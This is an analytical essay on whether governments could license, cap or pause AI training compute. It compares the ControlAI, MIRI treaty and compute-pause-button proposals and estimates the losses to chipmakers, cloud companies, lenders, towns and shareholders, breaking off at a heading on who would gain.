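# The political feasibility of licensing, capping or pausing AI computing power

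## What licences, caps and pauses on computing power would require

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, together with the chips and data centres that supply it. The most capable models have needed enormous amounts of it, so lawmakers and campaigners have looked to compute as a means of controlling AI development. The first rules only required developers to report training runs above a certain size or to assess the resulting models. Stronger proposals would require a government licence for large clusters of chips, legally cap the size of training runs, or halt frontier development (work on the most capable models) under an agreement that the participating countries could verify. Whether such rules could become law, and last, is a political question, but answering it requires knowing what each rule would forbid and to whom it would apply.

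### Compute, FLOP and thresholds

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the model predicts its data well, and inference means running the finished model for users. Both require vast amounts of simple arithmetic, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the capacity of a computing cluster in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed.

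A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), which places additional obligations on its developer. A threshold can also apply to hardware. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on cloud companies with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. Methods of counting training compute differ. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge, whereas the AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. A developer near the threshold could therefore exceed it by one method but not the other.

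Pistillo and colleagues explain that training compute appeals to regulators because a developer can estimate it before the run starts, an outsider can verify it afterwards, and universities and small companies stay far below the regulatory threshold. But it is only a proxy for danger. They cite research suggesting that, about every nine months, better algorithms improve models as much as doubling the training compute would, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become steadily more capable. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing thresholds also ignore inference, although a developer can now make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time before it answers.

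Large training runs need equipment that is hard to obtain unnoticed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory those chips depend on, and that only the Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chip-printing machines. The data centers are also conspicuous. The largest by electrical power, an Amazon site at New Carlisle that serves the AI company Anthropic, can draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026); the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI is a research group with no powers of inspection, but by September 2026 its *AI data centers* explorer used satellite images, permits and company documents to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's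 AI compute.

How long a cluster needs to reach a threshold follows from a short calculation. Analysts express capacity in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Real training runs achieve only part of the peak, and Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% in one of its cost estimates. Take Meta's Prometheus data centre, which Epoch AI put at 760,000 H100-equivalents in late May 2026, then the highest figure it had observed anywhere. (SpaceX's Colossus 2 has since overtaken it.) At 35% of peak speed, a run on the whole site would reach the European threshold in

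10²⁵ ÷ (760,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 38,000 seconds,

or about ten and a half hours. At 15% it would take roughly a day. The table repeats the calculation, at 35%, for other thresholds and for smaller clusters, among them Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents.

| Cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP |
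|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 21 days | 5.7 years | 57 years |
| 100 H100s | 3.3 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| Huawei Horinger | 6 minutes | 10 hours | 4 days |
| Meta Prometheus | 38 seconds | 1 hour | 10.6 hours |

The largest training run on Epoch AI's public record, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fifty times the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Prometheus could repeat it in about three weeks. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. Under the table's assumptions, a cluster of fewer than about 1,200 H100s could not reach the European threshold in that time.

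### From disclosure to a pause

Disclosure is the mildest requirement that a compute threshold can trigger. The developer tells the government what it is training, or where its clusters are, and can then carry on. Developers supply the figures themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no jurisdiction it examined has an independent technical means of checking them. A stricter rule would require outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies, but warns against relying on pre-training compute to decide which companies need auditing, because later stages of training and compute spent at inference now matter more than they did.

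A licence requires a developer to get permission before it trains a model or builds a cluster. A cap sets a ceiling on computing power that nobody can get permission to exceed. A pause halts frontier work that was lawful when it began. A verified pause does so in several countries at once, with checks that let each country confirm that the others are complying. Since mid-2026, AI companies have also used the word "pacing" for a weaker measure that slows the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has a plan of this kind.

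People have meant different things by "pause". In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a debate later that year among people who all considered AI dangerous but could not agree on what a pause meant. Some meant a stop just before dangerous systems appear. Others wanted a halt until a regulator was in place, or a total stop with no end date. Hardly anyone defended the six-month pause. The objection was that chips would keep improving during so short a pause, so capabilities would jump when it ended instead of rising gradually.

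Licences, caps and pauses can be ranked only roughly by strictness, because the number in a rule can matter more than its type. For example, a cap at 10²⁹ FLOP would stop nobody today, while a licensing authority that refused every application would in effect impose a pause.

### A licence: ControlAI's regulator

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes, which Britain and the United States opened to study advanced AI, into independent regulators that can refuse licences. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* describes three licences.

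- A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The application would have to include detailed plans for reducing risk, with procedures for shutting the system down.
- A cloud provider or data-centre operator would need a compute licence for capacity above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. It would have to track its hardware and establish who its customers are, much as banks do.
- A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the product made the model significantly more capable.

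The compute licence (more generally, a cluster licence) would apply most widely. Its threshold is equivalent to about 100 H100s, which cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, and is a thousandth of the threshold in Biden's order. Many operators that will never train a frontier model would have to apply, but the rule would be difficult to evade by splitting up the work. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP within nine months without a licence, anyone would have to link about a dozen clusters, each just under the threshold.

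Training below 10²⁵ FLOP, and owning a smaller cluster, would remain legal without a licence. But under ControlAI's brief, nobody could build an AI of any size that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, can escape the environment its makers assigned to it, lacks a robust argument for its safety, or improves or develops other AI systems. Violators could lose their licences, see the regulator delete their models and face criminal prosecution. The ban on AI that improves other AI is probably the most disruptive. Some large technology companies were already saying in 2025 that AI wrote a substantial part of their code, and a strict reading of the ban would cover code for the next model. A legislature would have to vote on these outright bans as well as on licensing.

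### A cap: the draft treaty from MIRI

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition of states to cap the size of AI training runs worldwide (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). They think that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could well lead to human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

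Their full draft treaty (2025) would regulate training runs by size. Anyone could train with up to 10²² FLOP without permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to report the run in advance to a new international body and provide all the code and data. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, as well as further training above 10²³ FLOP of models that existed before the treaty.

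The treaty would enforce these limits through rules on chips. Within 120 days of its start, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Owners would keep their chips but could not move them without the international body's consent. A factory would have to stop producing AI chips if inspectors could not track its output, and the United States and China could jointly limit how many chips the world makes in a year. The threshold of 16 exempts hobbyists while making illegal training slow. Sixteen H100s would need nearly six years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by the table above, or two on the more demanding assumptions of Scher and colleagues. They think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to locate but admit that one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

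Limits on hardware would not work for long if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, so ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The treaty therefore also restricts research into training general-purpose AI more efficiently, spreading training over many unmonitored sites, and making better AI chips. An international office would decide which of this research may continue under supervision and which nobody may do, publish, fund or teach.

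The treaty would still let companies run existing chatbots in monitored data centres and let developers build specialised systems for medicine or driving, above the ceiling if the international body made an exception. But it would stop the development of frontier models. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP by the middle of 2025, and Grok 4 exceeded it five hundredfold. Although the treaty is formally a cap, it would work as a verified pause, which could last for decades, until researchers have succeeded for years at making AI systems do what people intend. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. They also state that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and suggest approaching it in stages, beginning with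 transparency and confidence-building measures.

### A halt: the Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, first released June 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button", a system that could stop all training above some ceiling at short notice. The paper starts with how to make a halt possible and leaves its terms mostly open. It mentions 10²⁵ FLOP only as an example of a ceiling, and a panel of experts would revise the ceiling as methods improve.

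The main mechanism is a licence for each chip. A national regulator or treaty body would give every advanced chip a budget of FLOP, and the chip would count its own operations and shut down, or slow severely, once the budget ran out. The operator would then have to ask for more. The authority could approve renewals automatically in normal times and refuse them to impose a pause. Chipmakers would need permission from national regulators to produce above a quota, exporters would need a licence for each sale abroad, and customers renting large amounts of compute would have to prove their identity and declare their planned use. Training above the ceiling would be illegal, as would trading in unregistered chips. Smaller training runs and the running of existing models would remain legal, as long as the chips' budgets were renewed. The proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would not ban research,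 so better algorithms would gradually undermine the ceiling unless the panel kept lowering it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that chip licences relying on the chip's built-in software could be ready within a year. However, a well-funded owner might tamper with them, and hardware that resists tampering is several years away.

Expiring chip licences would stop training unless the authority renewed them, whereas under an ordinary prohibition the state has to act to stop a training run. A deadlocked committee or a missed deadline would therefore produce a halt, which would make a pause easier to sustain. The need for renewal also gives chip owners a strong reason to oppose the system's installation, even if its sponsors promise never to use it.

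### Adoption, survival and enforcement

When judging whether a compute rule is politically feasible, it helps to ask separately whether it can be adopted, whether it would survive a change of government, and whether anyone would enforce it. The usual test, whether a proposal could get the votes, is too narrow because it covers only adoption.

Adoption depends on veto points, the stages at which a person or body can stop a proposal. An American bill can be stopped by a committee chair, a vote in either chamber, a failure to get 60 votes in the Senate, a presidential veto or, once it is law, a court. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The MIRI treaty would face veto points in Washington and Beijing before it took effect. It would also create new ones afterwards, because its governing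 council would act only by consensus. These would protect the cap, since either the United States or China could block a proposal to loosen it.

Measures that are easy to adopt are often easy to reverse. Biden's 2023 executive order was quick to adopt because it needed no vote in Congress, but President Trump revoked it on entering office. A statute takes longer to pass and to repeal. Durability matters most for the stricter proposals. A twenty-year halt would have to outlast five American presidential elections and any changes of leadership in China. In the 2023 debate, Matthew Barnett argued that a pause might instead prove hard to end, and he pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent.

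A rule can also stay in force but have little effect. A duty to report compute is weak if nobody checks the reports, and the power to delete a model is useless if the regulator is afraid to use it against one of the country's largest companies. The literature on compute treaties has concentrated on the technical side of this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the enforcement measures in eight proposals but deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty frictions. They note that a lower threshold makes more actors capable of a violation and enforcement more expensive, which is a problem for any rule that must tighten as algorithms improve.

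### Concentrated losers and diffuse winners

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard account of why some groups get their way in politics. Suppose a rule costs five companies $10 billion each and brings 300 million people a benefit worth $200 each. The total gain of $60 billion exceeds the total loss of $50 billion. Yet each company has good reason to spend hundreds of millions on lobbying against the rule, and can easily see whether the other four are doing their share. No citizen would spend more than $200 to support it. Most would spend nothing, because a single contribution changes little and people who contribute nothing receive the benefit anyway, so only the companies organise.

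Compute rules fit this pattern closely. Every data centre that has held the record for computing capacity since August 2024 belongs to one of five companies: Google, SpaceX, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This concentration makes compute easy to regulate, but it also makes it easy for the owners to organise. The beneficiaries include everyone whom an AI catastrophe might harm, but if the rules work, they won't see the catastrophe that was prevented. Many of them also use AI and would notice the rules' drawbacks sooner than their benefits.

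George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation, because the state can keep out their rivals. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when regulated firms shape a rule to serve their own interests. Licences are more prone to this than the other designs, because an established company can afford the paperwork and a newcomer may not be able to. Even the MIRI cap might suit some incumbents, because it would leave existing models on the market while forbidding anyone to train a better one. The industry might therefore divide over licences and unite against a halt, though a company that is behind its rivals could see a halt differently.

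A government can also offer side payments, which are benefits for parties that would lose from a rule, in return for their acceptance. The Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest as a model for chip production, paid American farmers to grow less. The MIRI treaty would give states a similar reason to join, since only members could own large clusters or buy AI chips freely. The MIRI proposal also notes that the Constitution would require the American government to compensate owners if it seized their chips. Side payments work best when the losers are few and their losses are easy to price, which is true of the owners of existing chips but much less true of investors who have paid for profits they expect from models that nobody has trained yet.

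Laws whose benefits are spread across the public sometimes pass despite opposition from a concentrated industry. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson gave car safety and clean air laws as examples, and credited advocates who could put the industry on the defensive, often with the help of a scandal or crisis. Later scholars use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that brings a problem to the attention of the public and politicians at the same time. Such an event helps most with adoption. A rule passed in a crisis still has to survive industry lobbying after public attention fades, which tends to happen within months.

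## Who would lose, and how much

A strict compute rule would first hurt the companies that make, own and rent AI chips. These companies have borrowed heavily and signed multiyear contracts, and their shares make up a large part of Americans' savings. The losses would therefore reach many people outside the industry, and opponents of a rule could speak for insurers, pension savers and building workers as well as themselves.

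### How a loss would spread

If a law forbade training runs larger than any already completed, a developer planning a bigger one would rent less computing capacity than it had intended. Its cloud provider would order fewer chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia would buy less memory and book less production at Taiwanese factories. This could happen within a few months.

The effects on buildings and debt would take longer. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes a common way to pay for a data centre. A company created for the purpose owns the site. Investors supply some of the money, and the company borrows the rest from private credit funds and other institutions. A giant cloud company, or "hyperscaler", takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, and its rent covers the debt payments. BIS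 calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler depends on the loan but most of the debt does not appear on its balance sheet.

The cost of Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, for example, is $27 billion, and its bonds yield 6.58%, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The investment firm Blue Owl Capital owned 80% of the venture that built the data centre. If the venture borrowed the full $27 billion at that rate, it would owe about $1.8 billion a year in interest.

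If a rule left a site like this without enough legal work, who lost money would depend on the tenant's contract. Under a "take-or-pay" contract, the tenant owes the money even if it uses nothing, so the lenders are safe as long as the tenant is solvent. If the tenant can leave, the lenders have a claim on a building worth less than the loan, unless the tenant has guaranteed part of the building's value.

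A dispute in New Mexico shows how politics can affect such a contract. In September 2026 the software and cloud company Oracle told Blue Owl that it could not pay on time for a planned data centre, according to *The Coming AI Meltdown* (Kuttner, 2026). Oracle blamed late permits and protests, and invoked force majeure, a clause that usually covers wars and natural disasters. Kuttner, a critic of the boom, puts the sum at $18 billion and notes that courts have been sceptical of similar claims. A national ban on the work itself would probably be a stronger basis for such a claim than a late permit. If so, a compute rule would move some losses from tenants to landlords and their lenders.

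Investors value a company by the profits they expect, so share prices would fall as soon as a bill looked likely to pass, well before anyone missed a payment. Legislators would face the fall in prices while they could still change their votes.

### Chipmakers and their suppliers

Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI and has more to lose than any other company. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Net income was $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), or about 56 cents for every dollar of sales.

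*Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter and growth of about 75% in its 2028 fiscal year. The last three quarters of the current fiscal year alone should bring in roughly $342 billion, so growth of 75% would add at least $257 billion in a year. Investors have paid for this growth, and a limit on chip production would threaten it even if it spared Nvidia's present sales.

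Nvidia has also promised to buy from its own suppliers, and these commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. With a gross margin of 74.8%, the goods Nvidia sold in the quarter cost it about $29 billion, so the commitments equal more than thirteen quarters of purchases at the current rate. They make sense only if sales keep growing fast. If orders fell, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it could not use, or its suppliers would have to release it and absorb the loss. Many of those suppliers are in Taiwan and South Korea, so those two governments would also have a reason to object.

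### Cloud companies and AI developers

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are projected to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, according to figures in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026). These figures include some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Goldman Sachs projected in August that worldwide capital spending on AI would pass $1 trillion this year, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026).

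If the law stopped these companies from training larger models, they could still use their chips to run existing ones for paying customers, and most have other profitable businesses. But they are less financially secure than they were a few years ago. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) cites a European Central Bank finding that free cash flow, the money left after investment, turned negative this year at most American hyperscalers. They now need to borrow to cover the difference.

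AI developers have fewer alternatives. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its filing to sell shares to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that figure along with quarterly revenue of $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a pause, but it would have to become several times larger to meet these commitments, which would be difficult if the law stopped it from improving its products.

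Anthropic's suppliers would lose sales, and their shares in the company would lose value. Amazon and Alphabet both sell computing power to Anthropic and own part of it, and Lichtenberg notes that gains on those shares have raised their reported income. Nvidia has stakes in Anthropic, in its rival OpenAI and in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Finance professors on a University of Chicago panel disagreed about how dangerous such links are. In Chicago Booth Review, Darrell Duffie of Stanford argues that they make the system more fragile. Jonathan Parker of MIT thinks that chipmakers' loans to their customers keep losses inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. If Parker is right, a compute rule would do less harm to the public than the industry is likely to claim.

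### Lenders

The Federal Reserve examined the financing of data centres in detail for the first time in November 2026. It found that seven large technology companies had more than $1 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion in take-or-pay contracts and guarantees of property values, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). None of this appears as debt in the companies' accounts. The debt they do report should exceed $800 billion by the end of the year.

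A day later the ECB published a total of over $4 trillion for the same seven companies plus Anthropic. Anthropic's commitments may explain much of the difference between the two totals, though the central banks used different methods. These totals are the most the companies could owe over many years, and far exceed any likely loss. They probably count some money twice, since Anthropic's payments to a cloud company help that company pay its own landlords and suppliers.

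The Federal Reserve estimates that bonds and other public debt linked to advanced computing now exceed $1.1 trillion. The borrowers have issued about 31% of all investment-grade corporate debt outside the financial sector this year, up from less than 6% in 2023. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier portions. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, private credit funds and utilities.

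According to the ECB, the rapid move into debt "invokes historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles". Its researchers point to obligations that behave like debt but don't appear as debt, and to chipmakers that finance their own customers, which makes it hard to tell how much demand is real. If earnings disappoint, they expect the hidden debt to gradually move onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets and hurt their credit ratings. But the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) also finds that euro area banks have little direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets, although they could lose through their links with other lenders. In January the BIS bulletin *Financing the AI boom* (2026) had called the risks to financial stability moderate.

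Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, has estimated what lenders would lose if the AI boom collapsed. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (2026) reports his figures in *Internet Bubble Plus Subprime Crisis*. If the boom ended now, defaults on data-centre loans might cost about $50 billion, which the American financial system could absorb. If borrowing grows as he expects, a crash several years from now could bring loan losses of $2 trillion. His estimate concerns a bursting bubble, but a halt imposed by law would leave lenders with many of the same bad loans. Each year of delay would then make a halt more expensive and give more lenders a reason to oppose it.

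### Utilities, builders, towns and the military

A rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a traditional server rack, according to Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* (2026). Utilities are building power stations, substations and lines to meet this demand, and expect to recover the cost over decades. If a large customer closed, a utility would ask its regulator to let it charge the remaining customers more. Existing data centres would still need power under a cap on training, so the main risk is to equipment that utilities have ordered for sites that haven't opened yet.

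Construction is more vulnerable. Cailian Press names Caterpillar (backup generators), GE Vernova (turbines) and Eaton (electrical equipment) among the companies that have reported sharp growth from data centres. In *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), the state legislature's audit commission found that a typical data centre needs about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction but only about 50 to run it. A rule that stopped new centres but left existing ones open would therefore eliminate most of the jobs.

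The Virginia audit also looked at five localities where data centres were well established and found that the data centres supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue. A town near the top of that range might lose little revenue in the first year or two of a pause. But much of the revenue comes from taxes on computer equipment, which shrink as the machines age unless the owners replace them. Towns that have borrowed money or cut other taxes because they expected new data centres would run into trouble sooner.

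The money is almost irrelevant to defence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The total of up to $800 million is a thousandth of what the five cloud companies are investing this year. Under a cap, the military would lose access to better models and would have to trust that rival armed forces were obeying the same limit. MIRI's treaty would also let foreign inspectors into military clusters, and it is hard to see what payment would persuade a defence ministry to accept that.

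### AI's share of American growth

Politicians who would accept losses for a few technology companies may be less willing to risk a recession. Estimates of how much growth depends on AI differ greatly. Van Nieuwerburgh found that AI infrastructure was driving nearly all growth in American GDP by late 2025, according to Columbia Business School. Barclays, cited by Cailian Press, attributed up to 25% of growth in the whole of 2025 to AI investment.

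Estimates of how much AI investment contributes to economic growth depend heavily on the method. The simplest method is to divide the increase in a category of investment by the increase in GDP. The Harvard economist Jason Furman did this in 2025 for information-processing equipment and software, which made up about 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. Without them, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%. The share is so high partly because the category is broader than AI and growth was unusually weak over this short period.

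Imports lower AI investment's share of GDP growth. If GDP rises by $600 billion in a year and AI investment rises by $300 billion, the share is 50%. But if $180 billion of that additional investment went on chips and servers from abroad, only $120 billion was American production, and the share falls to 20%. Furman suggested that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other industries, and might have made up about half of the missing growth.

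The effect of a sudden halt depends on the level of spending as well as its growth. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks AI infrastructure could average about 2.8% of GDP during the current expansion, a larger share than railways reached at their peak. Kuttner describes a report, presented at the Brookings Institution in September, that estimates the cost at $10.3 trillion through 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year. If spending of 2.8% of GDP stopped completely and half of it had gone on imports, the direct loss would be 1.4% of GDP, before any effect on jobs, lending or share prices.

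Economists disagree about whether a halt to data-centre building would cause a recession. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," Van Nieuwerburgh says. Furman calculates that even a complete halt, combined with a 30% fall in technology shares, would not cause one, mainly because so much of the equipment is imported. He thinks the worst outcome would resemble the fairly mild recession that followed the dotcom crash. The Harvard economist Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, would bet on greater damage, because nobody fully understands how the debts connect.

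### The November 2026 sell-off

Share prices in the week ending 20 November 2026 give some indication of what is at stake. The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to Croucher. The broader S&P 500 fell 3.7% on the Friday alone, leaving it more than 10% below its 6 October peak, according to *S&P 500 drops 3.7% as Nasdaq turns negative for 2026* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). Nvidia fell 23% over the week.

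Regulation of AI did not cause the sell-off. Interest rates were rising, and Anthropic's arrival on the stock market had made investors look harder at what AI companies were worth. Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive during a personal scandal. On the Friday, Nvidia's shares fell 14% after reports that American regulators were investigating its accounts, according to IANS's *Nasdaq posts worst week since Covid-19 pandemic over AI-linked fears* (2026). However, the analyst Dan Ives listed the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and the backlash against data centres among the causes, so fear of future limits may have contributed. Nobody has separated its effect from that of the other causes.

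The episode is a useful measure of exposure because nothing physical changed. No data centre closed, and Nvidia had just announced that its revenue had doubled. Doubts about future profits alone removed $4 trillion, and a law that ruled out part of those profits would give investors a more lasting reason to sell. However, some of the fall was probably panic, since prices rose sharply after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the following Monday.

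Households are more exposed to a fall in share prices than they were during the dotcom crash. Cailian Press reports that shares now make up 35% of American household wealth, against 26% at the dotcom peak, and that AI-related companies account for almost half of the S&P 500. A 10% fall across all shares would reduce household wealth by about 3.5%. The richest 1% own more than half of the shares and mutual funds that individuals hold, so they would bear most of the loss. But their spending has supported the economy, and many other people have retirement accounts that follow the index. The White House's unusual intervention in the Nvidia board's decision about Huang suggests that a president might closely watch the market's reaction to a compute rule.

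### How the losses differ by rule

The table compares a licensing system that approves most applications, a cap that limits training runs to the size of today's largest, and a verified pause that also restricts chip production. In all three cases, companies can keep running existing models.

| Interest | Licence | Cap on training runs | Verified pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers and suppliers | Some orders arrive late | Growth slows, but demand for inference chips remains | Most new orders disappear |
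| Cloud companies | They must check customers and track chips | Some training sites switch to running models | Unfinished sites lose their purpose |
| AI developers | Small companies struggle most with the cost | The leader cannot use its larger budget to stay ahead | No company can sell a better model |
| Lenders | They charge more, in case the regulator refuses | Losses centre on sites built for a single training customer | Defaults spread among unfinished projects |
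| Shareholders | Modest loss | Loss of part of the growth they expected | Loss of most of that growth |
| Utilities, builders and towns | Little change | Fewer new sites | Construction largely stops and tax revenue declines |
| Defence agencies | They seek an exemption | They need assurance that rivals obey the cap | They must also admit inspectors |

Losses under a licence would be smaller but uncertain. A single advanced AI campus can cost more than $8 billion, according to Columbia Business School, and the owner would have to borrow much of that before knowing whether the regulator would approve the training run that justified building it. Lenders would charge for that risk even if the regulator never refused anyone. Companies could reduce the risk by getting approval before they build, so they would have good reason to fight over when the regulator decides rather than whether licences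 should exist.

A cap's effect depends on how quickly developers would have outgrown it. A cap just above the largest existing training run would initially cause almost no losses, but the losses would grow each year. Investors would price in those future losses immediately, while most workers and towns would not yet notice anything. A pause would hurt all of these groups at about the same time, making it easier for them to form a coalition against it.

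### A worked example of stranded capital

Stranded capital is investment that loses value because a rule forbids the use it was made for. A rough estimate multiplies annual spending by the share meant for forbidden training, and then by the share of value that the owner cannot recover by running existing models instead. With $700 billion of spending, 50% for forbidden training and 40% of its value unrecoverable, the result is

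$700 billion × 0.50 × 0.40 = $140 billion.

Better figures exist for some of these inputs. The five large cloud companies are spending nearly $800 billion in 2026. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted in *TMT Predictions 2026* (2025) that inference would take about two thirds of AI computing this year, which leaves about one third for training. The estimate here assumes that a strict rule would ban all of that training, though it might ban only some. If the unrecoverable share stays at 40%, the estimated loss falls to about $107 billion.

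The share of value that owners cannot recover is mostly guesswork. The same chips can usually both train and run models, which suggests the share is low. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its operating loss in the third quarter, so customers seem to be waiting for any capacity that becomes available. But if all training chips switched to inference, the supply of inference would rise by half. Its price would fall unless demand rose as much, and some of that demand depends on the better models that the rule would prevent. The table uses shares from 10% to 80%.

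| Annual spending | Share for forbidden training | Value that owners cannot recover | Stranded capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 billion (illustration) | 50% | 40% | $140 billion |
| $800 billion | 33% | 10% | $27 billion |
| $800 billion | 33% | 40% | $107 billion |
| $800 billion | 33% | 80% | $213 billion |
| $1 trillion (worldwide) | 70% | 80% | $560 billion |

The last row is close to a worst case. It uses Goldman Sachs's worldwide figure and a training share based on Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI put about $5 billion of its $7 billion computing budget for 2024 into research and training. Few other companies devote that much of their computing budget to these uses. The highest row is twenty times the lowest, mainly because it is uncertain how well the chips could be reused. Studying the demand for inference would therefore do more to improve estimates of a compute rule's cost than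 refining the spending figures would.

All but the last two estimates are below $150 billion, a large loss that the industry could survive. The estimates cover only one year's purchases and omit both chipmakers' lost orders and the future profits that shareholders expect. Those profits matter far more than the losses counted here. In the November sell-off, shareholders lost nearly forty times the central estimate of $107 billion within a week. Investors could therefore be furious even if a government fully compensated the owners of stranded chips.

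### Could slower spending prolong the boom?

Some investors think a slowdown would be good for the industry. Ed Yardeni, a market analyst, argued in October that shortages of capital and electricity, and the political backlash against data centres, are "healthy for the durability of the AI boom". He reasons that companies choose projects more carefully and are less likely to overbuild when money is harder to get. Richard Saperstein, the chief investment officer of Treasury Partners, told Reuters that slower spending would extend the cycle and could free up cash at the hyperscalers.

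Some evidence suggests that shareholders already want restraint. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on 29 October, the worst day in the company's history, after it reported more negative cash flow and kept to its spending plans. Ma also cites the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, which expects a slower expansion to ease inflation and reduce pressure on long-term interest rates. Without restraint, AI companies could repeat the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than anyone needed and many went bankrupt before demand caught up.

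But these arguments support a gradual slowdown, or a licence with predictable conditions, much better than a legal ceiling such as MIRI's treaty. Yardeni expects the hyperscalers to keep spending, and warns that shares could fall further if the constraints get worse. The telecoms networks became useful again because customers eventually wanted them, but under a lasting cap, larger training runs would stay illegal however much demand grew. The case for restraint also assumes that companies can still choose the best projects, and a rule based on FLOP might forbid the most profitable ones. Even with a gradual slowdown, each company would prefer its rivals to slow down first, and chief executives have disagreed in public about whether to do it together.

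### Who would gain

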